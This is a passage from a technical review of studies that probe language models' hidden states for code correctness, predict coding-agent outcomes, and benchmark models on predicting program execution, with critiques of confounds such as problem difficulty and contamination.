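No setting was best everywhere, though. On HumanEval, the same direction scored 65 to 75% at the last token and 50 to 64% when averaged over the program, but on BigCodeBench the last token gave only 48 to 54%. The only reliable choice was to compute the direction from averages rather than principal components. Formatting also mattered: when the researchers rebuilt the original study's setting with each model's standard chat format, it scored 8 to 17 points lower on BigCodeBench than the original study had reported.

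In the follow-up, the researchers also tried to isolate the fault. The two functions for summing odd numbers differ in much more than the starting position, since one uses a loop and the other a single expression. A direction fitted on such pairs could pick up any of these differences. The researchers therefore made wrong programs by changing one detail of a correct one, such as `a + b` to `a - b`, and kept the 32,494 versions that failed the tests. Directions fitted on these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. The next table compares their scores on the original four-way test, in per cent, with those of directions from the other sources. MBPP+ is a benchmark of beginner-level tasks.

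| Fitting pairs | Authors of right and wrong programs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | different | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| MBPP+ | different | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Synthetic tasks | same | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Same benchmark, one fault inserted | same | 19.6 | 47.6 |

Cleaner pairs gave a worse direction, although the researchers had expected a better one. Having a language model rewrite the faulty programs in a different style, while keeping the same fault, made almost no difference. The choice of layer was part of the problem on BigCodeBench, but even at the best layer the fault-isolated direction was right only 36.8% of the time. They conclude that telling a program from a slightly broken copy is a different property from judging independent attempts.

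A more specific explanation for the BigCodeBench results is authorship. Of the four sources, only the two whose right and wrong programs had different authors gave directions that beat chance. In the other two, the same author wrote both. On HumanEval, all four sources did well above chance, so something closer to correctness probably contributes there.

Either way, the experiments seem to have found a collection of cues whose usefulness depends on which programs one compares. The results count against a single "correctness" direction that any good method would find. If a model had one, directions from different sources should roughly agree, and removing irrelevant differences should help.

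Small faults do leave some trace in other models. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, DiffuCoder, correct programs were still distinguishable from versions with small changes, such as `<` replaced by `<=`, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks. When the changes were made to code that DiffuCoder itself had written, the AUC was 0.77. These scores are too low for reliable fault detection, but differences in style can't easily explain them.

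Finding the faulty line also holds most of the style constant, because all the lines come from the same program. In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) had models repair incorrect programs automatically and used the changed lines as labels. When a program was known to be wrong, the three lines that the probe ranked as most suspicious included a faulty one in 81% of cases in the best setting. The task became much harder when correct programs were mixed in. The 81% also needs to be compared with a baseline that accounts for program length, since three lines are a large part of a short function.

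Causal evidence about correctness is scarce. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. According to Silva and colleagues, Tahimic and Cheng found a direction that the model needs to write correct code, and directions that predict errors, but none that predict correctness. The first result goes beyond what a probe can show. But a direction can be necessary for correct code without representing correctness, since removing anything the model needs for programming would also cause more failures.

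### Predicting success before the code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied the probe earlier, before the model had written anything. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, made one attempt at each of 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and 40.1% of the attempts passed. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attempt would pass.

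On problems not used to train it, the probe had an AUC of 0.881. Longer prompts tended to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore removed the part of each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers that could be predicted linearly from prompt length, and the probe's AUC was still 0.842.

At this point the program doesn't exist yet, so the model can't know how it behaves. The hidden state is also the same for every attempt at a problem, because attempts differ only once tokens are sampled at random. The probe therefore can't predict which attempts will succeed. At most, it can predict how often this model solves the problem, which is one definition of the problem's difficulty.

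Problem difficulty also seems able to produce a score this high. The problems are graded easy, medium or hard. If each grade made up a third of them and the model solved 85% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium and 5% of the hard (40% overall), a predictor that used only the grade would have an AUC of 0.87. These pass rates are invented, and the study doesn't report the real ones or test the grade as a baseline. But the model's later attempts suggest that success depended heavily on the problem. The model retried each of the 266 problems it had failed up to four times, with the error message in the prompt, and solved only 20 of them.

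Klassert's probes, which used hidden states from the generated code, reached an AUC of 0.90 on the same benchmark. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differed, but a probe that measured the correctness of the finished program should outperform one that used only the question by more than this.

The probe may still rely on some knowledge of programs. A model could represent a problem as easy because it has already worked out a solution, or because it looks like many solved problems in its training data. Separating these possibilities from general difficulty requires comparing attempts at the same problem that have different outcomes.

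In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) changed one character, three characters or a whole token in a prompt, and had three large code models write a program for each version. The models always chose their most probable token, so only the prompt could change the result. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made a model leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. The researchers then trained a separate probe for each combination of task, programming language and model to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, whether the code would both work and be secure.

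The average AUC was about 0.70 for each model. Because the task was fixed, general difficulty can't explain this result. The probes did better on flaws that involve an extra step in the program, such as checking a user's input (0.753), than on those that depend on one local choice, such as a weak encryption setting (0.674). The researchers suggest that the model determines a function's structure before it starts writing and makes local choices only when it reaches them.

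That would be a modest form of planning, but a simpler explanation is possible. Each token had up to 18 damaged versions, and a random split put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A probe could therefore learn that damage to a certain word leads to a flaw, without detecting anything about the code to come. Splitting the data by position in the prompt would test this.

### Coding agents that edit real projects

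A coding agent changes a program as it works, so a probe can target the program's current state as well as the final result. Silva and colleagues recorded two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as they worked on real problems from SWE-bench Verified (500 problems from Python projects) and SWE-bench Pro (731 problems in several languages). At each step, the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file, edit it or run tests, and receives the output. The models made up to ten attempts at each problem, for 22,714 runs in total. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits.

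After every edit, the researchers saved the project and tested it. They labelled each version for four properties: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether a test that used to pass now fails. Every hidden state then received the labels of the latest version. They trained linear probes on five layers and always kept all runs on the same problem in the same set. The table shows the AUC at the best layer:

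| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes the tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fewer tests fail | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| A passing test now fails | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

For the two properties in the middle rows, probes on the middle layers scored best. In Qwen on Verified, the AUC for passing the tests rose from 0.65 at the first layer to 0.83 at the 31st, then fell to 0.75 at the last, so the information isn't simply in the latest tokens. For whether the code compiles, the first layer's scores on Pro were already close to the best, at 0.76 in Laguna and 0.73 in Qwen. This may be because a probe can detect the programming language from almost any line of code, and the share of versions that compile probably differs a lot between languages.

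Probes for passing the tests also worked on the benchmark they weren't trained on. At the best layer, a Qwen probe trained on Pro scored 0.78 on runs from Verified, and a Laguna probe trained on Verified scored 0.65 on runs from Pro. Probes for compiling dropped to about chance on the other benchmark. The transfer rules out the simplest worry about the correctness probes, that they had memorised particular projects.

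### What the shuffled labels leave open

The study's only control was to train the same probes on randomly shuffled labels, which gave a score of 0.50. This shows that the evaluation doesn't produce high scores by accident, for instance by letting test labels into the training data, but it shows little else. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, so no probe could do well on new problems, whatever information the real probes were using. Hewitt and Liang's control task is stricter, because a probe can do well on it by memorising.

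The real probes could use the stage of the run. The agent usually reads files for a while before its first edit, and until then every hidden state has the labels of the original program. That program fails the tests, since otherwise there would be nothing to fix, and by definition it can't have fewer failing tests than at the start or a newly broken one. The label for three of the four properties is therefore always "no" before the first edit.

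Suppose half of the hidden states come from before the first edit, and half of the rest belong to a program that passes. A probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything would have an AUC of 0.83. The proportions are again invented, but they show that a probe could score about as well as the best ones in the table without detecting whether an edit is right. Scoring only the steps after the first edit would remove this cue, but Silva and colleagues don't report such a score.

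The agent also runs tests and reads the results. Once the context contains "2 failed, 31 passed", a probe that predicts failure may only be detecting that line, just as a probe can find a value that a model has already written in a trace. The agent's tests may differ from the benchmark's, but their results will often agree. The steps between an edit and the next test run are more informative, because the model has changed the program but has not yet seen what the change did. The study doesn't separate these steps from the others, or compare the probes with a classifier that reads the visible text.

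### Twenty-five steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the labels that the program would have up to 50 steps later. They call the distance over which this works the agent's "latent programming horizon". To keep the same hidden states at every distance, they used only runs of at least 50 steps and left out the last 50 steps of each. For Laguna, these are the approximate AUCs for passing the tests:

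| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that agents represent programs up to about 25 steps before writing them, because the program 25 steps later is often the one the agent already has. In 38% of all runs, the agent made at most one edit. Most of the long runs used here probably had more, but an agent can easily spend 25 steps reading files and running tests without changing any code.

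If 70% of passing programs still pass 25 steps later, and 70% of failing programs still fail, then repeating the current label gives an AUC of 0.70 when both labels are equally common, which is higher than either result at 25 steps. A probe that reads the current label imperfectly would score lower, and could fall within the reported range without detecting any information about later changes. Jin and Rinard compared their probes for future robot states with a baseline of this kind. Silva and colleagues report no such baseline in the main results or the appendix.

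The shape of the curve also fits these explanations. When the probe predicts further ahead, more of the labels come from after the first edit, so knowing whether the agent has started editing helps less. This could account for much of the steep early fall. Prediction hardly gets worse between 25 and 50 steps ahead, which suggests that at this range it relies on something that doesn't change during a run, such as the difficulty of the problem.

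Only cases in which the label changes can provide evidence of real anticipation. An experimenter could start from steps where the program fails, keep only the runs in which the agent edits the program within the next 25 steps, and test whether a probe predicts which edits will fix it.

### The same problem, with different results

Problem difficulty affects all of these scores, even on problems the probe has never seen, because those problems also differ in difficulty and a model may well represent it. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) explain the effect with two problems from Django, a Python web framework. An agent attempted each problem ten times, and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its problem's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs,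 but only 0.50 within either problem, because it uses no information about individual runs.

The ordinary score, which pools all runs, is a weighted average of two parts:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ compares a successful and a failed run of the same problem, $A_{\text{between}}$ compares runs of different problems, and $w$ is the share of comparisons of the first kind. In Laguna's runs on Verified, $w$ was about 0.0007. A pooled AUC is therefore almost no evidence of whether a predictor can distinguish a successful run from a failed run of the same problem.

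The researchers applied this to the runs that Silva and colleagues had recorded on Verified. They trained linear probes on hidden states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 of the agent's turns to predict whether the run would eventually succeed. Within problems, the AUC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one setting, at 0.551, was significantly better than chance. The Laguna data, from 142 problems with mixed results, were enough to rule out a within-problem AUC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

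Probes did recover other information from the hidden states, identifying the project with an AUC of up to 1.00 and the length of the run so far almost perfectly. A baseline that used only that length had a higher pooled score than the best hidden-state probe at every point tested, by 0.03 to 0.09, but it performed at chance when comparing runs of the same problem.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) found the same with predictors based on the text of the run and simple counts. After 5,000 tokens, four predictors had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.97 when runs from all problems were pooled, but close to 0.50 when runs were compared within the same problem. Even a monitor trained on 16,818 pairs of runs on the same problem, one successful and one failed, scored 0.50.

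These results weaken the case for a long programming horizon. If an agent's hidden states represented the program it was going to write, they should help predict which of its ten attempts will work. The results don't refute the claim that hidden states represent the current program. After at most ten turns, an agent may not have edited anything yet, so its attempts may differ little, and the final result can depend on much later edits.

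Differences between runs become easier to detect as the runs go on. In an older set of runs by Llama models, a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour had a within-problem AUC of 0.51 after one turn and 0.60 after ten. In Silva and colleagues' study, predictors of this kind reached 0.66 on complete runs. Weaker agents were also more predictable. Among 17 models in another set, the within-problem AUC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

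Information about difficulty can also help decide which problems to spend tokens on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and found that choosing problems by how often another model had solved them led to up to 3.5 times as many solutions as taking the problems in turn. Stopping runs that looked likely to fail didn't help. The researchers estimated that it would start to help only at a within-problem AUC of 0.84 to 0.93.

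Neither study reports the comparison that would settle whether the probe tracks the correctness of the current program. Silva and colleagues' data would allow it, because they contain up to ten attempts at each problem, with test results for every version of the code. One could take two attempts at the same problem, both just after an edit and before any test run, and check whether the probe scores the working edit higher than the failing one.

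## Asking models to predict what code will do

The most direct way to test whether a model knows how a program behaves is to show it the program and ask what will happen. This is called execution prediction, and it is a prompted test because the question is put in words. But most of the models tested learned about programs from general training, so their knowledge is implicit in Bogomolov and Zharov's sense. That is changing as developers train models on these tasks. *CWM* used execution traces in training, and *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards models during training for consistent answers.

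Researchers can ask even commercial models to predict what code will do, though outsiders can rarely probe those models' internals, and they can check every answer by running the code. But most tests let the model write out its reasoning, so a correct answer may show only that the model can work through a program one line at a time.

### CRUXEval

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. Gu and colleagues had Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, write 102,000 short Python functions that use the standard library, along with inputs for them. They kept the functions that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without notes, then picked 800 at random, each 3 to 13 lines long. In output prediction, the model being tested gets a function and an input and has to give the result. In input prediction, it gets a function and a result and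 has to give any input that produces that result.

Here is one of the items, with simplified names:

```
def f(a):
    n = len(a)
    for i in range(1 - n, 0):
        a.append(a[i])
    return a

f([2, 6, 1, 3, 1])
```

The list has five elements, so `i` runs from -4 to -1. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, and the list grows at every step, so the end keeps moving:

| i | List before the step | Element added | Element added by a reader who uses the original list |
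|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 | 6 | 6 |
| -3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 | 3 | 1 |
| -2 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| -1 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 | 6 | 1 |

The correct result is 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6. GPT-4 answered 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1, which is what the last column gives. This is the same kind of mistake as missing the update of x in the four-line program.

Success on one task doesn't guarantee success on the other, even for the same function. Another item removes any a's from the end of a string and then any e's. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the a's aren't at the end when the function tries to remove them. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the e's came off first, yet it found an input that does return "xxxxaa".

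In January 2024, GPT-4 correctly predicted 63% of outputs and 67% of inputs on CRUXEval when it answered directly, and 81% and 75% when it wrote out its reasoning. The best open models reached 44% and 47% without written reasoning. Models that were better at writing code weren't always better at predicting what it would do. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama trained further on material from GPT models, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, a test of writing code, compared with 53.7% for Code Llama, but did no better than Code Llama on CRUXEval.

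In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) report output-prediction scores of 99% on the benchmark for both OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gu and colleagues estimated that the choice of items alone moves a model's score by about 1.5 points, so the benchmark can no longer rank the best models. The items and answers have also been public since January 2024, so newer models may have learned some of them during training, a problem known as contamination.

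### What newer benchmarks add

Several benchmarks keep CRUXEval's format but change what the model has to predict. REval covers which lines execute, what values the variables hold, which path the program takes, and what it outputs. Its consistency score penalises a model for answering a question correctly after failing an earlier one that the answer depends on. For example, it would penalise a model that gets 5 for the four-line program after losing track of x. ThrowBench uses programs that fail, and the model has to predict the exception. BigO(Bench) covers how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input.

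Other studies change the programs or the task. *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) use code from real projects. *PLSemanticsBench* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives models the written rules of a small programming language and has them act as its interpreter. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) has models alter an input so that a program takes a different path. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) measures whether models predict what an action changes, and gives no credit for repeating what stays the same.

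| Benchmark | Study | What the model predicts | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSense | Roy and colleagues | Values, branches, loop counts and shared memory addresses in Python, C and Java | 4,495 questions from 744 projects | Claude 3.5: 20% on blocks of three Python statements (2025) |
| RE2-Bench | Liu and colleagues | Inputs, outputs, loops and branches | 1,200 problems, half of them complex | Gemini 3 Pro: 78.4% of outputs for simpler code, 44.4% for complex code (December 2025) |
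| PLSemanticsBench | Thimmaiah and colleagues | Final state, rules applied, or the whole trace | 492 programs | All 11 models did worse when the language's rules changed (2025) |
| DexBench | Hasanov and colleagues | Lines that run, and an input that reaches a different branch | 445 pairs of questions | Claude Sonnet 4: both right in 80% of pairs (2026) |
| ScratchWorld | Lin and Zhang | Which parts of the state change, and to what | 892 questions | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% with the program visible (2026) |

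Anthropic and Google have released newer models than the Claude and Gemini versions in the table, so the low scores for those versions may be out of date.

Models score much lower on real code than on CRUXEval. No model in the CodeSense study got more than half of single Python statements right, and the best models scored under 30% on C. Some of the hardest statements call library functions, so a model has to recall what the function does as well as follow the code.

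Liu and colleagues measured the effect of complexity. They scored every problem on nine measures, such as nesting depth and calls to outside libraries, and kept only problems that were clearly simple or clearly complex. The complex half contained no problems from earlier benchmarks, including CRUXEval. On a subset of 500 problems, ten models correctly predicted an average of 72.3% of outputs for the simple code and 36.1% for the complex code. Even *CWM*, which was trained extensively on traces, predicted only 34.0% of the complex outputs correctly.

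Strict marking explains some of the difficulty of input prediction. An input can be an object with many fields, and one wrong field makes the whole answer wrong. On complex code, the models got 28.2% of inputs completely right but 60.8% of individual fields. The gap was small for outputs (36.1% against 40.2%), so strict marking can't explain the low scores there.

### Two questions about the same program

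Each DexBench item pairs two questions about one program. The model must first list exactly which lines run for a given input, then change the input so that the program enters a branch it had skipped. Hasanov and colleagues argue that a model needs a causal understanding of the program to get both right, and that the joint score is therefore a better measure than the score on either question alone.

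The scores don't support this very well. If success on one question were unrelated to success on the other, the joint score would be the product of the two separate scores. For Claude Sonnet 4 it nearly is:

| Source of programs | Lines that run | New input | Product | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| PythonSaga, harder programs | 59.6% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 55.3% |

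Grok-4 and GPT-5 Mini show the same pattern. Answering one question correctly hardly makes these models more likely to answer the other correctly, which is surprising if both answers depend on understanding the same program. The two questions may be hard for different reasons. Listing the lines requires tracking the run exactly, whereas a model can often find a suitable input by looking only at the condition that guards the branch. When Hasanov and colleagues left out the original input, so that the model had to invent one from scratch, GPT-5 Mini's score on the HumanEval programs rose from 77% to 93%. Models evidently don't need to work out how the original run would change in order to find a suitable input.

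### Scores that copying can't earn

A program's state mostly stays the same from one step to the next, so a model can look accurate by copying the previous state. Lin and Zhang show this with Scratch, a visual language in which users stack blocks to make games and animations. In one game, pressing the right arrow moves a basket up to 40 steps. The basket starts at position 208 and the edge of the screen is at 240, so it stops at the edge. It catches an apple there, and the score rises from 7 to 8. Only six of the 496 fields in the game's state change, so a predictor that copies the old state gets 98.8% of the fields right.

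ScratchWorld's main score therefore counts only changes, and a model that just copies the earlier state earns zero. A model gets credit for a field if it predicts that the field changes and gets the new value right. The score combines the share of the model's predicted changes that are right with the share of actual changes that it predicted correctly.

When the models saw the state and the action but not the program, the best of them, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 30.0%. On real users' projects, all seven models scored 0%. These results are weak evidence about knowledge of code, because the models had to guess the game's rules. With the program visible, every model improved by at least 22 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 14.0% to 55.4%. This second condition properly tests whether models can predict execution, but it covers only 17 questions in which something changes, all from artificial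 games. Each question counts for about 6 points, so the ranking of the models means little.

### Changing names and comments

A behaviour-preserving change leaves the right answer as it was, so a model that follows the code should do equally well before and after it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) applies this idea, as do Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*. Lam and colleagues used the 800 CRUXEval functions and 479 questions from LiveCodeBench, which come from 85 human solutions to exercises on the website LeetCode. They tested 17 models from 2024, which had to predict outputs without writing out their reasoning. These are the average falls in percentage points:

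| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Names replaced with neutral ones | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Conditions written in a roundabout way | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Irrelevant code added | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three of these changes | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Misleading comments added | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Misleading print statements added | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hint about the result added | 7.1 | 17.8 |

The difference in the first row arises because CRUXEval functions are all called `f`, so there was little information in the names to remove, while the LiveCodeBench functions had names that describe what they do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.7 points on CRUXEval and 16.8 on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues see this as overreliance on natural language.

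The lower scores with neutral names show that the models use names, but doing so is often reasonable. If a function called `largest_gap` is correct, a model can find its output by working out the largest gap, without following the code. Names may also help a model recognise a LeetCode exercise it has seen in training. In either case, the lower score is the better estimate of how well the model follows code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still got 57% right with neutral names, so it can't have relied only on names.

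Misleading comments are a harsher test because they contradict the code and Python ignores them. They also lengthen the program, which could hurt performance by itself. The irrelevant code gives a rough estimate of that effect, and it hurt performance less than the comments did on both sets of questions. Still, trusting a false comment is different from not knowing what the code does, and many programmers would also be misled by one, at least if they had to answer immediately.

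The models were less sensitive to these changes when they wrote out their reasoning, but misleading comments and print statements still lowered scores by up to 14% in relative terms. Models trained to reason at length were mostly less affected, but they used two to three times the usual number of tokens. One of them, QwQ-32B, sometimes got stuck on a false hint and wrote more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens.

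### Why GPT-5.2 fell from 99%

Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs as well as the code. For each of 684 CRUXEval programs they made ten new inputs by changing the original to other values of the same type. In separate tests they rewrote the code, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, or renamed the variables with common names from unrelated projects. These are the percentages of correct outputs for four of their 14 models:

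| Model | Original | New inputs | All ten new inputs right | Code rewritten | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Llama 8B, trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 29.7 | 61.7 | 61.3 |

GPT-5.2 lost 20 to 24 points no matter what the researchers changed. Five small open reasoning models, three of them trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, scored between 38% and 67% on the original inputs and lost at most 3 points on the new ones. Spiess and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 is brittle, and suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be less brittle because its developers compressed it.

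The new inputs can't have been much harder, since the other models did about as well on them as on the originals. That leaves a cause specific to GPT-5.2, and a later test in the study offers a clue to it. The researchers added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt and reran the original programs and inputs. GPT-5.2 now scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. About 4 points of the fall on the originals came from predicting exceptions that don't occur. The rest of the fall almost exactly matches how much better GPT-5.2 had previously done on the original inputs than on the new ones.

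GPT-5.2 scores 76 to 80% in every condition except the published items with the published prompt, where it scores 99%. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation for the 99%, because OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.2*, gives August 2025 as the end of the model's training knowledge, well after CRUXEval came out. But the model would have to have learned the items together with their usual prompt, because a remembered answer should survive a change of instructions when the function and input stay the same.

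Another possibility is that the model reasoned more in some runs than in others. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings, and by default GPT-5.2 does not reason before answering. *GPT-5 の Reasoning.effort に何が指定できるか?*, a developer's test published on the Japanese programming site Qiita, found that GPT-5 Nano reasons at a medium level by default. This difference would explain why the smaller model did better, without a theory about compression. A score of 76 to 80% would also be good for a model that answers without reasoning, compared with the 63% that GPT-4 achieved in January 2024. Rerunning all the conditions at two fixed levels of reasoning would be inexpensive and would probably show whether this explanation is right.

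Whatever the cause, the column for all ten new inputs shows how errors are distributed across programs, which an average over single inputs would hide. If GPT-5.2's errors were spread evenly, its 79.6% accuracy on single inputs would mean getting all ten right for only 10% of programs, because $0.796^{10}$ is 0.10. It gets all ten right for 56.1%, so it seems to follow most of the programs reliably and to have trouble with particular ones.

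### Predicting exceptions

Some of the new inputs made programs crash or run forever, and Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of these cases separately. For example, asking for position 4 of a three-element list raises an `IndexError`. GPT-5.2 predicted the right exception in 14.8% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6% and GPT-5 Nano in 72.0%.

The standard prompt asks the model to complete a statement with the function's output, without saying that the function may raise an exception. When the researchers added a sentence and an example about exceptions, the scores rose to 80.6%, 98.2% and 88.5%. Most of the models' wrong answers were therefore due to what the prompt left out. Hu and Levy warn that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, and here that applies to some of the strongest models of early 2026.

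Type errors remained a partial exception under the standard prompt. They were the most common failure, with 358 cases, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted only 28% of them, compared with 76% of value errors. Python raises type errors for many problems, from a wrong number of arguments to looping over something that isn't a collection, so they may be harder to recognise.

### Swapped and unfamiliar symbols

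A model could also predict outputs from familiar patterns in its training data, without applying the language's rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this by changing the language. In one version, `+` means subtraction and `-` means addition. In another, rare symbols replace the usual operators and keywords. The prompt gives the rules in full, so a model that applies them should do as well as before, but all 11 models did worse. With the ordinary rules, the reasoning models were good at predicting final values, and some were good at it even when programs had loops nested five deep. But all the models did poorly at listing the rules applied or writing out the whole trace. Including the rules in the prompt helped with simple programs but often hurt with complex ones.

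Writing a long trace without a slip is difficult in itself, so a simpler task gives clearer evidence. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, only asked whether a program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it breaks. They took 491 of the same programs and made five broken copies of each: one divides by zero, one takes a remainder by zero, one uses an undeclared variable, and two have a loop command outside any loop. These are the accuracies in per cent for the short programs written by people, with one of two formats for the rules:

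| Model | Ordinary symbols | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with written reasoning | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with written reasoning | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, answering directly | 70 | 57 | 39 |

Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on habits from training and don't systematically apply the rules they are given, but this is too sweeping for DeepSeek-Qwen. It lost only one point when the symbols were unfamiliar, so it can apply new rules very well on short programs. It did have trouble when a familiar symbol had a new meaning, which is good evidence of habit.

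The problem may also be narrower than the 22-point drop suggests. The swapped language uses `*` for division, so a program that divides by zero looks like one that multiplies by zero. Those programs make up a sixth of the test, so a model that always read `*` as multiplication but made no other mistakes would score 83%, slightly above the scores of the three strongest models. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero drops when the symbols are swapped.

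Qwen2.5-Coder shows a different weakness, a larger drop in performance with unfamiliar symbols. Habit can't be the cause, because those symbols have no usual meaning in code. The model seems to need familiar symbols to recognise what a program is doing.

Scores are lower on longer programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 786 lines, DeepSeek-Qwen scored 89% with ordinary symbols, 58% with swapped ones and 68% with unfamiliar ones. It handled new rules well on short programs, but not on these.

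### Controls that would separate the causes

A lower score after a change can mean that the model lacks knowledge, that it relied on a name or a habit, that the new item is harder, or that it had remembered the old answer. RE2-Bench shows that difficulty alone can lower scores substantially. Gemini 3 Pro's output score is 34 points lower on complex code, with no misleading text involved. Irrelevant code and roundabout conditions also make an item harder, so a lower score after adding them doesn't prove that the model had been matching familiar patterns.

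New items would separate remembered answers from the rest. Gu and colleagues' method can produce as many functions of the same kind as anyone needs. Suppose an experimenter tests a model on the published functions $P$ and on new ones $N$, then makes the same edits to both. With $A$ for accuracy, the part of the fall that comes from remembered answers is roughly

$$[A(P) - A(P_{\text{edited}})] - [A(N) - A(N_{\text{edited}})]$$

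Extra difficulty and confusing names affect accuracy on both the published and the new functions, but a model can lose a remembered answer only on the published ones. If its accuracy fell from 99% to 76% on the published functions and from 79% to 76% on the new ones, the loss of remembered answers would account for about 20 of the 23 points lost on the published functions.

To test the effect of names, an experimenter needs three versions of each program, with helpful, neutral and misleading names. Comparing the model's predictions on the neutral version with those on the other two shows how much helpful names improve them and whether the model follows a misleading name instead of the code, which is a failure to follow the program. Gorgone and Carcassi used misleading variable names to test this for types, and a function called `largest` that returns the smallest element would test it for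 outputs.

Tests that use only behaviour-preserving changes also can't expose a model that ignores small edits, since it would pass all of them. Such a model would fail if some edits changed the result, as replacing `x = y * 2` with `z = y * 2` does in the four-line program. *MLIRBench* (2026) uses pairs of this general kind for MLIR, a form of code that compilers use internally. A model is given a program and a mutated version and predicts how they behave, and its predictions are checked against what happens when both run.

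## Predicting test results, running time and memory in real repositories

The programs in the last section are mostly short, and the questions are mainly about values and branches. In June 2026, Bogomolov and Zharov of JetBrains Research tested twelve models on predicting test results, running time and memory use in large projects. They concluded that even the strongest models seem not to understand how software runs, as opposed to how people write it.

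### One test, ten answers

The cases come from SWE-bench Verified, in which each problem has a known fix and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Bogomolov and Zharov ran such tests on the code before and after the fix. A tracer recorded whether the test passed, which exception it raised, its peak memory, and the 20 functions and 20 lines that used the most time and the most memory. They measured running time in a separate run because tracing slows the program. They then reduced the share of problems from Django, which dominates the benchmark, leaving 435 cases.

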